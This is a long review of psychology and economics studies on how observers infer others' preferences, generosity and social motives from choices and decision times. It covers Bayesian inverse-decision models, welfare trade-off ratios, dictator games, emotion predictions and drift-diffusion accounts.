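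Jern and colleagues also tested whether observers expect others to make mistakes. If people always took the option with the highest utility, observers would learn nothing from seeing someone repeat a choice. The researchers showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative under that assumption. In every pair, participants judged one to be better evidence, as the softmax model predicted. But observers may allow for less error when the choice is about money. Jern and colleagues point out that people probably wouldn't expect anyone to choose at random between 10 dollars and 20.

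The journal published a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to "People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making"* (2018), which anyone reusing the paper's exact figures should check.

These experiments were about liking candy and tolerating shocks, and nobody else gained or lost from the choices. Social motives are harder to infer in at least one respect. In the model, a bag's value is the sum of its items' values, but someone who dislikes inequality cares about the gap between two people's payoffs. The method can handle a utility function that includes this gap. Other researchers have studied whether people can also account for it by comparing them with an ideal observer on money trade-offs.

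### Could people be using simpler cues?

People might reach the same conclusions without working backward through a model of choice. The older view in social psychology was that observers rely on surface features of a choice. The psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis argued in 1965 that an item tells us more about a person's preferences if only the chosen option has it. In 1974 Darren Newtson added that the evidence that someone wanted an item is stronger if the chosen option contains few other items, or if the person gave up many items to get it.

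These rules don't specify what to conclude when they conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A, turning down a bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel takes X alone, turning down C alone and E alone. Lee gave up more items, which suggests that he likes X more than Rachel does, but Rachel's bag contained only X, which suggests that she likes it more. Newtson found that observers thought Rachel liked X more, and his rules could not explain why. Jern and colleagues repeated the comparison as one of eight in an online experiment with 160 people and got the same result.

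Their model predicts Rachel's lead over Lee without any extra assumption. If Rachel loves X, she will probably take it, because each alternative is a single item. Lee could love X just as much and still prefer another bag because of what else is in the bags, so his choice depends less on X. The predicted lead is small, and an experiment of this size could not test whether people's judgments matched the predicted size of each difference.

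Jern and colleagues also built the strongest feature-based model they could to compare with the inverse model. They listed ten features, such as the number of items chosen, the number given up and whether X was in every option, and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the students' rankings. This gave the feature-based model a considerable advantage, since the inverse model had no weights fitted to the rankings. The feature-based model still could not beat the inverse model with candy, even using all ten features, but with shocks it needed only two features to do so.

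A fairer test is to predict cards that were not used in the fitting, so the researchers repeatedly set aside five of the 47 cards. On average, the rival's rankings of those cards correlated with the students' at 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. A form of regression that favours fewer features and smaller weights raised the rival's figures to 0.85 and 0.88. The inverse model was still clearly better for candy, but the two were nearly equal for shocks.

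The results for individual students show the same contrast. In the candy group, the feature-based account needed at least four features to match the inverse model for most students' rankings, and for 13 of 41 students even ten were not enough. In the shock group, a single feature did better than the inverse model for 21 of 39 students, though not always the same one. Five different features each worked best for at least one student, and the feature-based account does not predict which feature a student will use.

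The two accounts could both be right. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report on the same ranking task, Jern, Lucas and Kemp suggested that inverse decision-making might describe the problem people are solving, while features describe the mental shortcuts they use to solve it. They then rejected the feature-based account as psychologically implausible because it needed so many features. In their 2017 paper, they conclude more mildly that the analyses do not discredit the feature-based account. This seems right, given how well simple features predicted many students' rankings of shocks.

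An observer of a dictator game might notice only simple features of a choice, such as whether the chooser took the larger payoff or left the recipient worse off. Another might use Bayes' rule to infer which of the four types the chooser is likely to be. A choice of (4, −2) over (0, 0), in which the chooser gains 4 and the recipient loses 2, could help to show which method people use. An observer who relies on the cue "gained at someone else's expense" should think less well of the chooser, while one who uses Bayes' rule should think the chooser slightly more likely to be an altruist than before.

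### Several motives from one public choice

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to social motives, using "Split or Steal", the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, because stealing never pays less than splitting and sometimes pays more. But contestants split about half the time.

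In this game, unlike a dictator game, the result depends on both players. A player may steal out of greed, or because they expect the other player to steal and don't want to look like a fool. An observer has to work out what the player believed as well as what they wanted.

Houlihan and colleagues began with Fehr and Schmidt's formula and gave the player's own money a weight too. Their model averages over what the other player might do, using the player's own belief about how likely each choice is. They then added the audience. The player imagines what viewers would conclude from each action and gives those conclusions some weight. Leaving out the adjustment for the size of the pot, the utility of an action a is

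$$U_{\text{public}}(a) = U_{\text{private}}(a) - r_M\,\hat{w}_M(a) + r_A\,\hat{w}_A(a) + r_D\,\hat{w}_D(a)$$

Here ŵ is the weight that observers would infer from the action, with M for money, A for dislike of being ahead and D for dislike of being behind. Each r is how much the player cares about that part of their reputation. The minus sign means players don't want to look greedy. The observer is therefore reasoning about a player who is reasoning about observers.

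The researchers showed online participants a player's decision and asked them to rate all six weights, along with what the player had expected the other player to do. Participants thought a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, and was more bothered by being ahead and less bothered by being behind. They also thought the splitter cared more about not seeming greedy or exploitative and less about seeming a tough competitor. The model's inferences were very similar.

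A single choice between two actions can't determine seven quantities, so observers must draw much of the detail from what they already believe about how motives work. The researchers also supplied the list of motives, and people might not have considered reputation if they hadn't been asked about it. No one checked whether the ratings were true of real players. Houlihan and colleagues said explicitly that they were modelling how people reason about others, not how accurately they do it.

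In a second test of the model, other people judged how strongly a player would feel each of 20 emotions once the result was known. The model inferred the player's motives and expectations from their choice, compared these with the outcome and predicted emotions from the comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions matched people's judgments at 0.85. A version that ignored what the choice revealed about motives scored 0.76, and a version with only monetary motives scored 0.66. The money-only version may have scored lower partly because it predicted all 20 emotions from two quantities, while the full model used 19.

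The version that ignored motives is the more useful comparison for the debate about surface features. It still used the pot, both choices and the payoffs, and it came fairly close to the full model. It did much worse at predicting differences between people. The researchers paired each of 20 players with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councilman about to run for higher office. When each of these men chose to split, observers thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of, and they expected him to feel more envy if the other player stole. The full model used one group's ratings of each player's motives to predict how another group's emotion predictions would differ from those for an unnamed player. Its agreement with the second group's predictions was modest, at 0.44, but the version that did not infer motives from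 the choice reached only 0.09.

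## How well do people judge a stranger's concern for others from a few choices?

For many purposes, a person affected by someone's choice may need to know only how much the chooser would give up for them, not the chooser's exact motive. The welfare trade-off ratio measures this willingness. A chooser with a ratio of 0.5 towards someone would give up as much as 5 dollars for that person to get 10.

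Observers can only estimate this ratio if choosers behave as though they had one. Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, tested this by asking students to choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for a friend or an acquaintance. In one series, students chose between 75 dollars for the other person and a varying amount for themselves. A student who keeps 49 dollars but gives up 34 dollars has a ratio between 34/75 and 49/75, or roughly 0.45 to 0.65. A consistent student switches at most once in a series of ten choices, and random answers would produce that pattern only 1.1% of the time. American students were consistent in 83% to 88% of the series and Argentine students in about 69%. Mixing up the order of the questions made little difference.

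The ratio often depended on who the other person was. The American students averaged 0.62 towards friends and 0.34 towards acquaintances, and the Argentine students 0.75 and 0.50. Among 73 Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, the average was about 0.45 for friends, acquaintances and siblings alike. So even if an observer learns a chooser's ratio towards one person, the chooser may treat others quite differently. All the money was imaginary, though Delton and colleagues cite other American studies in which people chose similarly with real money.

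### Two choices to see, five to predict

Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, asked whether people can estimate the ratio from just two choices. In their binary dictator game, the chooser either takes some money and leaves the recipient nothing, or gives the recipient a different amount and gets nothing. Participants were the recipients, so they judged how much the chooser valued them.

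Each participant judged ten choosers. For each one, they saw two choices, rated how angry and how grateful they felt, and then estimated the probability that the chooser would give in each of five other games. In those games, giving would earn the participant 30 dollars and cost the chooser 39, 27, 16.50, 7.50 or 1.50 dollars. The two original choices stayed on the screen, and participants got no feedback on their predictions.

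Quillien and colleagues ran the study once with 100 people online and once with 100 undergraduates. They excluded about a third of each group, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 63 and 67 people.

No money changed hands, and participants knew that a computer had generated the choosers. The researchers asked them to imagine each chooser as a different acquaintance. The study can show whether people draw sensible conclusions from two choices, given what they expect of their acquaintances. Because the choosers were not real people, it cannot show how often participants would judge a real stranger correctly.

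### The ideal observer

Quillien and colleagues compared the predictions with those of an ideal observer, which assumes that choosers have the altruist's utility function, x + wy, where the altruism weight w is the welfare trade-off ratio. Taking x dollars is worth x to the chooser and giving y dollars is worth wy, so the chooser gives if w is greater than x/y. This fraction is the price of giving, the amount the chooser loses for each dollar the recipient gains.

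Choosers also make mistakes. The model doesn't use the softmax rule for this. It assumes that choosers misjudge the price by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.16, so that

$$P(\text{give}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w - x/y}{0.16}\right)$$

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in the bracket. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 gives half the time when the price is 0.5, and about 84% of the time when it is 0.34. Under this rule, multiplying both amounts by ten has no effect on how often people make mistakes. Under the softmax rule with a fixed temperature, it would make mistakes rarer.

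The researchers used the choices of 479 other people to estimate the noise. To estimate the prior, they asked the undergraduates to predict the choices of 20 imagined acquaintances about whom they knew nothing. A normal distribution with an average ratio of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.01 best fit these predictions. Taken literally, this means that participants expected about 29% of their acquaintances to have a negative ratio and about 33% to value the participant more than themselves. People probably don't think this of their acquaintances. They tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and cautious answers near 50% would make the prior look wider than it is.

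A single ratio is enough to describe choices in this game, but only because the game cannot separate the motives behind it. One person always ends up with nothing, so every option is unequal. Consider a chooser with an altruism weight a, an envy parameter α and a guilt parameter β below 1. Taking x dollars is worth (1 − β)x to them, and giving y dollars is worth (a − α)y. When both amounts are positive, they give if

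$$\frac{a - \alpha}{1 - \beta} > \frac{x}{y}$$

The fraction on the left serves as w, so even a perfect estimate of w would not show whether the chooser is kind or uncomfortable about being ahead.

### Same money, different ratios

The researchers designed the choosers so that adding up the money would not help. Five choosers gave both times and five took both times. Within each group, the totals were the same (apart from a $2 error for one of the givers), but the choices implied different ratios. The table shows the two extremes of each group.

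| Chooser | One choice | The other choice | Ratio the model inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave 29 dollars, passing up 29 | Gave 96 dollars, avoiding a loss of 15 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave 35 dollars, passing up 5 | Gave 90 dollars, passing up 9 | 1.04 |
| F | Took 50 dollars instead of giving 29 | Took 10 dollars instead of giving 6 | 0.36 |
| J | Took 1 dollar instead of giving 35 | Took 59 dollars instead of giving 0 | −0.49 |

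A and E each gave up 14 dollars in total to give the participant 125. But A once gave up a full dollar for each dollar the participant received, which suggests a ratio above 1, while E never gave up more than 5/35 of a dollar, or about 0.14. E may value the participant as much as A does, but E's choices never required showing it. If each could now keep 27 dollars or give the participant 30, the model's formulas put the chance of giving at about 95% for A and 58% for E.

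F and J each gained $60 and cost the participant $35. F refused to give when each dollar given would have cost F about $1.70, and most people would also refuse at that price. J refused to give up even $1 to let the participant have $35. According to the model, F would give up $7.50 to give someone $30 about 55% of the time, and J would do so about 2% of the time.

Participants' average predictions were very close to the model's. Across the 50 predictions, the correlation was 0.978 in the first study and 0.988 in the second. Individuals' predictions matched the model's less closely, with a median correlation of 0.86 in the first study. Compared with the model, participants gave fewer probabilities near 0 and 100 and distinguished slightly more sharply between choosers who had given and choosers who had taken.

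A participant could get a fairly high correlation just by noticing who had given and how much giving would cost. In a stricter test, predictions still followed the inferred ratio among choosers with the same totals, so people were doing more than adding up the money. When the inferred ratio rose by one standard deviation, predictions rose by 0.33 standard deviations in the first study and 0.52 in the second.

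This does not prove that participants used anything like Bayes' rule, because judging givers by the highest price they paid and takers by the lowest price they refused would put the choosers in the same order as the model. No chooser in the study gave once and took once, so participants never had to weigh one kind of evidence against the other. Quillien and colleagues suggest studying inconsistent choosers next.

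The close match also depends on the prior. The researchers had originally planned to use a prior based on how the 479 people actually chose. The study's supplement, *Rational Social Valuation Inference in Humans* (2022), reports that with that prior the correlations fall to 0.86 and 0.877, and the effect of the inferred ratio among choosers with the same totals falls to 0.09 and 0.16. The researchers had reason to switch, because an ideal observer should start from what the participants believed. But the actual choices clustered around a ratio of 0, well below the 0.55 that participants expected on average. People seem to have reasoned well, but they expected others to be more generous than that sample was.

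In his doctoral thesis, *A computational framework for social valuation inference*, Quillien also tested whether people know which choices are most informative. He showed participants pairs of dilemmas that someone had faced and asked which of the two decisions they would rather know. On average, they picked the one from which the ideal observer would learn more about how much that person valued them.

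### What makes people angry

Participants were angrier with takers who had lower inferred ratios, even though all five takers had cost them the same total. After controlling for the totals, anger was 0.44 standard deviations higher in the first study and 0.73 higher in the second for each one-standard-deviation fall in the inferred ratio. With the originally planned prior, the effect was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.13, but still statistically significant.

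Quillien and colleagues see this as support for the "recalibrational" theory of anger, which holds that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment and that people become angry when someone seems to value them too little. For example, you would probably be angry if someone ruined your scarf by wiping tomato juice off her face with it, but much less angry if she ruined it to stop her child's wound from bleeding.

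In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated an earlier study of six societies by asking 225 Brazilians how angry they would be in imagined conflicts. Anger rose with the victim's loss when the offender's gain stayed the same, and fell as the offender's gain rose when the victim's loss stayed the same. It was also higher when the offender had singled out the victim. The effects were moderate to large. The fall in anger as the offender gained more is the hardest result to explain if anger is a reaction to inequality, because a larger gain for the offender leaves the victim further behind.

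It is less clear that people's own estimates of the ratio make them angrier, because the anger analysis used the model's estimates. Participants who were angrier with a given chooser predicted slightly less giving from that chooser, but inattentive people could produce the same pattern by answering both questions at random. After a correction for attention, the link was weak, and according to the supplement, the data aren't strong evidence either way.

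Gratitude depended mostly on whether the chooser had given at all. Among choosers with the same totals, the inferred ratio had no detectable effect on gratitude in the first study and only a small one (0.10) in the second. This may be because the gifts were large. More than half of the gratitude ratings for givers were at the top of the scale, which left little room to rate gratitude higher for A than for E.

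### Learning who is generous and who pays well

A simpler account of how people learn about each other comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and prefers the options that have been most rewarding. On this account, people like those who have brought them the most reward. This can mislead them because past rewards depend partly on circumstances. A friend who didn't help you while they were ill may well help once they recover. *Learning from other minds*, a review of this research, argues that reward-based models also underestimate how much people can infer from a single observation.

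Quillien and colleagues' results count against a pure tally, but their participants won nothing and received no feedback. Leor Hackel, Bradley Doll and David Amodio had already tested the tally account where it should do best, in a game with repeated rewards. In *Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards* (2015), they had people choose again and again between players who shared money with them. The players had pots of different sizes, so a player could pay well without being generous. Bradshaw and McGettigan (2021), in *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, used these averages in their own version:

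| Player | Pot | Share given | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Someone who tallies rewards should prefer player 1 to player 2, while someone who looks for generosity should prefer player 2.

Hackel and colleagues found that people learned about both the rewards others provided and their generosity, but gave more weight to generosity. They did so even though following the rewards would have earned them more, according to Medical Xpress' *Character traits outweigh material benefits in assessing value others bring us* (2015). People also relied more on generosity when asked whom they would like as a partner in a later cooperative task.

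Participants can sometimes follow this preference without giving up points. In a later phase of Bradshaw and McGettigan's version, they saw how much each player had before they chose. If players 1 and 2 both had 50 points, player 2 could be expected to give 20 and player 1 only 10, so generosity was the better guide to the next payment. Outside the laboratory, observers often don't know how much a person has to give.

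Hackel and colleagues also described the players as slot machines that paid out different shares of a pot. People then relied more on reward, although the arithmetic was the same, so the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. In 2020, Hackel, Peter Mende-Siedlecki and Amodio found the same difference when they used identical abstract images for the people and the machines, so that only the description changed.

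Bradshaw and McGettigan replicated the main result with photographs of faces. Generosity influenced later choices about twice as much as reward did (0.48 against 0.22 on a common scale), and its influence was greater for people than for slot machines. With voices instead of faces, past generosity had no detectable effect on choices, though participants still said they liked the more generous players better. Perhaps participants found it harder to remember which voice had done what.

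Rewards still affect people's impressions of a partner, separately from the partner's generosity. *Reward Learning Positively Biases Widespread Impressions and Social Choice*, a preprint of four experiments, found that people preferred generous partners mainly in situations where generosity mattered. Their preference for partners who had paid them well was small, but it appeared in many kinds of situations and extended to unrelated traits. In a 2018 conference poster, *The Importance of Interaction*, Siri Loken, Hackel and Amodio reported that rewards affected people's choices beyond their impressions of character when they had played with the others themselves, but not when they had only watched.

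### Watching strangers share

*Observing others give & take* (Blain, Marks and colleagues, 2022) found that bystanders are far from indifferent to how strangers divide money, even though the choice doesn't affect their own rewards. The 67 participants saw 240 divisions of between 1 and 15 pounds, each supposedly by a different pair of strangers. For 32 participants, the chooser took some of the recipient's money, and for the other 35, the chooser gave away some of their own. A computer produced all the choices, but this time the participants didn't know. Just over a fifth suspected some deception, but leaving them out did not change the results.

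Observers felt bad when the chooser ended up with more than half and good when the split was equal. When the chooser ended up with less than half, observers' feelings did not differ reliably from neutral. In the giving version, observers felt worse about generous splits than about equal ones.

Blain and colleagues compared 30 formulas for these feelings. The best was

$$F = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 I + b_3\,S E + b_4 Q$$

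where S is the share the chooser ends up with, I is the difference between the two people's shares, E reflects the size of the sum, and Q is 1 for an exactly equal split and 0 otherwise. The table gives the weights, with feelings measured in standard deviations and shares running from 0 to 1.

| Term | Taking | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser's share (S) | −1.86 | −0.88 |
| Inequality (I) | −0.52 | −1.10 |
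| Chooser's share × size of sum (SE) | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Exactly equal split (Q) | +0.70 | +0.63 |

If a chooser in the giving version keeps 20% instead of half, the smaller share improves the observer's feelings by 0.26 standard deviations, but the inequality of 0.6 lowers them by 0.66, and the fact that the split is no longer equal lowers them by another 0.63. Ignoring the small effect of the size of the sum, the observer feels about 1.0 standard deviation worse than after an equal split, compared with about 1.6 worse if the chooser keeps 80%.

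The generous splits are essential to this analysis because, when the chooser keeps at least half of a fixed sum, researchers cannot tell dislike of selfishness from dislike of inequality.

Observers could also take money away from the chooser at no cost to themselves. They did so after 98% of selfish splits in the taking version and 87% in the giving version. They also punished equal splits 33% of the time when the chooser had taken half of someone else's money and 13% of the time when the chooser had given half away. The final division was the same in both cases, so observers were judging how it came about as well as the result. In the giving version, they punished generous choosers more often than equal splitters (22% against 13%), though not significantly more severely.

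The same formula, with different weights, best described the punishments. Selfishness had a larger effect on punishment than on feelings, while inequality affected both about equally. The weights from one version of the experiment predicted reactions in the other fairly well, accounting for about 50% of the variation in feelings and 64% in punishment. People might be more reluctant to punish generosity if punishing cost them something.

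Blain and colleagues did not ask observers what they thought the choosers cared about. An observer could conclude that someone who gives away 80% of their money cares a great deal about the recipient, and still dislike seeing the giver left with so little. Quillien and colleagues' participants, who were recipients themselves, showed no such mixed feelings. The giver ended each round with nothing while the participant got everything, and the most common response was the highest gratitude rating on the scale.

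## What do observers use besides the visible payoffs?

In most of the experiments described so far, observers could see both options and what each one paid, which people usually can't do in daily life. A colleague who puts 20 dollars into a collection may have had 25 dollars on her, or 500. She may have given at once or after a long pause, and she may not have known how much the money would help. Any of these facts could change what an observer should conclude from the 20 dollars.

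### When the giver's wealth is hidden

In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026) asked what people conclude from a gift when they don't know how much the giver had. The 129 participants, from the UK and the United States, played the recipient in a dictator game with imaginary money. Each giver drew one of ten balls from a raffle machine and got 100 dollars for one colour or 20 dollars for the other. Some participants saw a machine in which eight of the ten balls were worth 20 dollars, and the rest saw one in which eight were worth 100.

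Each participant judged 24 givers. They saw which ball the giver had drawn for half of the givers and a grey ball for the other half. They then saw the gift in dollars and rated from 1 to 7 how much the giver cared about them. The gifts were 0%, 15%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of what the giver had, so 15 dollars could be 75% of a poor giver's money or 15% of a rich giver's.

The model gives the giver the utility function

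$$U(a) = f(E - a) + \lambda f(a)$$

where a is the gift, E is the amount the giver started with and λ (lambda) is the welfare trade-off ratio. The function f turns money into utility. The softmax rule and Bayes' rule work as before, but the observer now has two unknowns, λ and E, and must average over the one they aren't asked about:

$$P(\lambda \mid a) = \sum_{E} P(\lambda \mid a, E)\,P(E \mid a)$$

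The observer works out what the gift would suggest about the giver's motives if the giver had 20 dollars and if the giver had 100, then weights the two answers by how likely each amount is, given the gift.

In the version that Horner and colleagues report, f is a logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. They add a constant, ε (epsilon), times the starting amount to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A giver who made no mistakes would then give a share s of their money when

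$$\lambda = \frac{s + \varepsilon}{1 - s + \varepsilon}$$

The best-fitting ε was 0.73. The table shows roughly what ratio each gift implies at that value, ignoring the prior and the giver's mistakes.

| Gift | Ratio if the giver had 20 dollars | Ratio if the giver had 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 15 dollars | 1.51 | 0.56 |
| 20 dollars | 2.37 or more | 0.61 |
| 25 dollars | Impossible | 0.66 |

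Only a rich giver can give 25 dollars, so that gift implies a ratio of about 0.66. A gift of 20 dollars might be a fifth of a rich giver's money, which implies a slightly lower ratio, or everything a poor giver had, which implies a much higher one. On these figures, the average ratio for 20 dollars is above 0.66 if the observer thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the giver is poor. That chance depends on the raffle and on how often people with 20 dollars give all of it away.

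Participants' ratings showed the same dip. When they didn't know the giver's wealth, they rated a gift of 25 dollars as less caring than a gift of 20. The standardised effect was small, at 0.12, but far too consistent to be chance. When they did know the giver's wealth, larger gifts always got higher average ratings. For gifts below 25 dollars, givers of unknown wealth scored lower than givers known to be poor and higher than givers known to be rich, as expected if people average over the two cases.

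Across the 48 combinations of gift, wealth, knowledge and raffle, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96. This figure warrants some caution because Horner and colleagues settled parts of the model after collecting the data. Their registered plan used f(x) = x instead of a logarithm. Under that formula, a giver with a ratio below 1 should keep everything and one with a ratio above 1 should give everything, so a gift of a quarter could only reflect a mistake or indifference. They switched to the logarithm because it fitted better and is more psychologically realistic. They also later added the two rival models and the step that converts an inferred ratio into a rating from 1 to 7.

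The two rival models were weak because both assumed that people judge givers only by the number of dollars given. Neither could explain why 15 dollars looks better from a poor giver than from a rich one, even when participants could see how rich each giver was. The dip is better evidence than the overall fit. It doesn't depend on the logarithm, since it should appear under any formula in which giving everything shows more concern than giving a quarter, as long as the observer thinks the giver could well be poor. The design may have contributed slightly to the dip, because no rich giver gave exactly 20 dollars and an attentive participant might have noticed.

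Participants did much less well with the odds. The true chance that a giver had 100 dollars was 0.2 for one group and 0.8 for the other, but assumed chances of 0.41 and 0.61 best fitted their ratings. The two groups' ratings of givers with hidden wealth did not differ reliably. People seem to have understood that a small gift could come from a poor giver, but they barely used what the raffle machine showed about how likely that was. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and it is common in other kinds of probability problems.

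The fitted prior for the ratio averaged −0.55, which would mean participants expected givers to wish them harm. Quillien and colleagues had found an average of +0.55 for imagined acquaintances. Horner and colleagues suspect the negative average is a quirk of the fitting, since the model did almost as well when they forced the average to be positive.

They also point out that giving more won't generally make people look worse. It does here because givers could have only two levels of wealth, so a gift above 20 dollars shows for certain which level the giver has. If wealth could take any value, an extra 5 dollars would reveal little about it. But where a gift does reveal the giver's wealth, someone who wants only to look generous may do better to give less.

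### Why a slow choice suggests a close call

If a chooser takes 5 points and leaves 1 when they could have split the points 3 and 3, an observer learns which option the chooser preferred but not by how much. The time the chooser took can help show how strong the preference was. The standard explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally that starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, with random movement along the way. The chooser decides when the tally reaches a threshold on either side. The tally drifts faster when the difference in utility is bigger.

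Let Δ be the utility of option A minus that of option B, k the drift per unit of utility and θ (theta) the distance to each threshold, with the size of the noise set to 1. The chance of choosing A and the average time are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\theta k\Delta}}, \qquad T = \frac{\theta}{k\Delta}\tanh(\theta k\Delta)$$

The first formula is the softmax rule with a temperature of 1/(2θk). *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also notes that without response times, the drift-diffusion model reduces to this rule, which economists already use. The table shows what response times add when θ is 2 and k is 0.5.

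| Difference in utility | Chance of taking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.0 |

An observer who sees only choices would need a very large number of them to tell a difference of 2 from a difference of 4, because the chooser almost always takes the better option in both cases, but the decision times differ by a factor of about two.

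Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, confirmed the pattern in binary dictator games. They reanalysed the decisions of 30 people in Zurich who had each played 120 games, and estimated each person's envy and guilt parameters from their choices. People were slowest to choose in the games where these estimates predicted they would be nearly indifferent.

They then tried to estimate the parameters from decision times alone. For each person, they took the slowest tenth of decisions, calculated the parameter value that would have made the person indifferent in each of those games, and averaged the values. For example, someone who dislikes being ahead is indifferent between (5, 1) and (3, 3) if their guilt parameter is 0.5, so a long pause over that choice suggests a value near 0.5. The results correlated moderately with the estimates from choices, at 0.56 for guilt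 and 0.44 for envy.

Response times were especially useful when choices did not distinguish between people. Konovalov and Krajbich took the games in which nearly everyone chose the same option and looked only at the people who had chosen it. Among the 20 such people in the guilt games, response times ranked them in much the same order as the guilt parameters estimated from all their choices, with a correlation of 0.84. For envy, the correlation was 0.50 among 26 people. Slow choices were also less reliable guides to a person's preferences. They matched the person's estimated preferences 90% of the time in one set of games and 88% in the other, compared with 96% and 94% for fast choices.

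Ordinary observers seem to know that hesitation suggests a weak preference. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 people videos of someone who took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items hidden in two bowls. Each extra second lowered the inferred strength of the preference by about 2.9 points on a 50-point scale. Nearly 10% of participants ignored the time and always gave the chosen item the maximum rating. In another experiment, participants might see someone take A over B quickly and A over C slowly. The choices alone don't show whether that person prefers B or C, but participants could use the times to predict that the person would choose C over B.

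Response times are now also used in training AI systems, which often learn from people's choices between two answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time a person took to choose as a sign of how strongly they preferred one answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses times to estimate the average preference of people who disagree, which choices alone can misrepresent. For example, if 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, a vote count favours the first even though the second may have the higher average utility.

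### Judging generosity from speed alone

Observers in these earlier studies saw choices as well as decision times. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*. They first recorded 16 students in Basel playing a binary dictator game for real money. Each option split a fixed sum, giving the chooser from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and each student faced all 55 possible pairs three times.

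The researchers described each chooser by a preferred share, P. An option that gives the chooser a share x has the value

$$s(x) = 1 - (x - P)^2$$

so the best option is the one closest to P. Because the sum is fixed, P cannot show whether a chooser who shares is an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality, as an earlier section explained. It measures only how much the chooser likes to keep.

Forty-six psychology students in Hamburg then served as observers. Each watched 12 decisions by each of the 16 choosers. They saw both choices and times for four choosers, only choices for four, only times for four, and neither for the other four. They could always see the two options. Before the first decision and after every fourth one, they guessed the chooser's preferred share, and at the end they predicted four new choices. More accurate guesses could earn them more money.

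The formula for value also shows why speed alone is ambiguous. For two options x₁ and x₂ with midpoint m,

$$s(x_1) - s(x_2) = 2\,(x_2 - x_1)(m - P)$$

The difference in value between the two options shrinks to zero as the chooser's preferred share approaches the midpoint between them. Suppose a chooser can keep 60% or 90%. A long pause suggests a preferred share of around 75%, while a quick decision suggests only that the preferred share is some way from 75%. Someone who prefers 50% and someone who prefers 100% are equally far from the midpoint, so they should decide equally fast, even though one takes 60% and the other takes 90%.

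More decisions can resolve this, as Konovalov and Krajbich explain with choices between money now and money later. If the next options are 50% and 80%, the midpoint falls to 65%. The first person should then slow down because the midpoint is closer to their preferred share, while the second should speed up because it is further from theirs. An observer would have to notice the change in speed and know that nothing else had caused it.

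Bavard and colleagues proposed a simple learning model for how people do this. The observer keeps a running estimate of the preferred share and moves it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \alpha\,(O_t - P_{t-1})$$

α is the learning rate, which is unrelated to the envy parameter, and O is what the observer takes the latest decision to mean. A decision counts as slow if it took longer than that chooser's average so far. After a slow decision, O is the midpoint of the two options. After a fast one, O is 1 if the chooser took the more selfish option and 0 if they took the other. If the choice is hidden, the observer assumes the chooser took whichever option is closer to the current estimate.

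Suppose the current estimate is 0.6, the learning rate is 0.2 and the options are to keep 50% or 90%. A slow decision moves the estimate to 0.62. A fast decision for the 90% moves it to 0.68. But if the observer sees only that the decision was fast, they assume the chooser took the 50%, because it is closer to 0.6, and the estimate falls to 0.48. If the chooser really took the 90%, the observer has moved in the wrong direction and is more likely to repeat the mistake next time. The reported version of the model also includes a weight for how much the observer relies on decision times instead of choices.

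The table shows how well observers did. The correlation is between their final guesses and the choosers' actual preferred shares. The last column shows how far average accuracy exceeded that of random guessing, in standard deviations. Random guesses would have scored 0.65, where 1 is a perfect guess.

| What observers saw | Correlation with actual preference | Advantage over random guessing |
|---|---|---|
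| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Times only | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| Choices only | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.84 | 3.5 |

People could therefore learn something about a stranger's generosity from decision times alone, but they learned much less than they did from choices. The researchers had not expected that adding decision times to choices would make no detectable difference. In the final test, seeing choices helped observers predict the chooser's new decisions, but seeing decision times had no detectable effect.

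Observers who saw neither choices nor times still beat random guessing, probably because a sensible guess about people in general is better than a random one. The options may also have revealed something about each chooser, because the researchers had picked six very fast decisions and six slow ones whose midpoints were close to that chooser's preferred share. They had also removed inconsistent choices and put the decisions in the order that made learning easiest, so 0.41 is closer to the best that observers could do with times than to what they would manage with a typical run of decisions.

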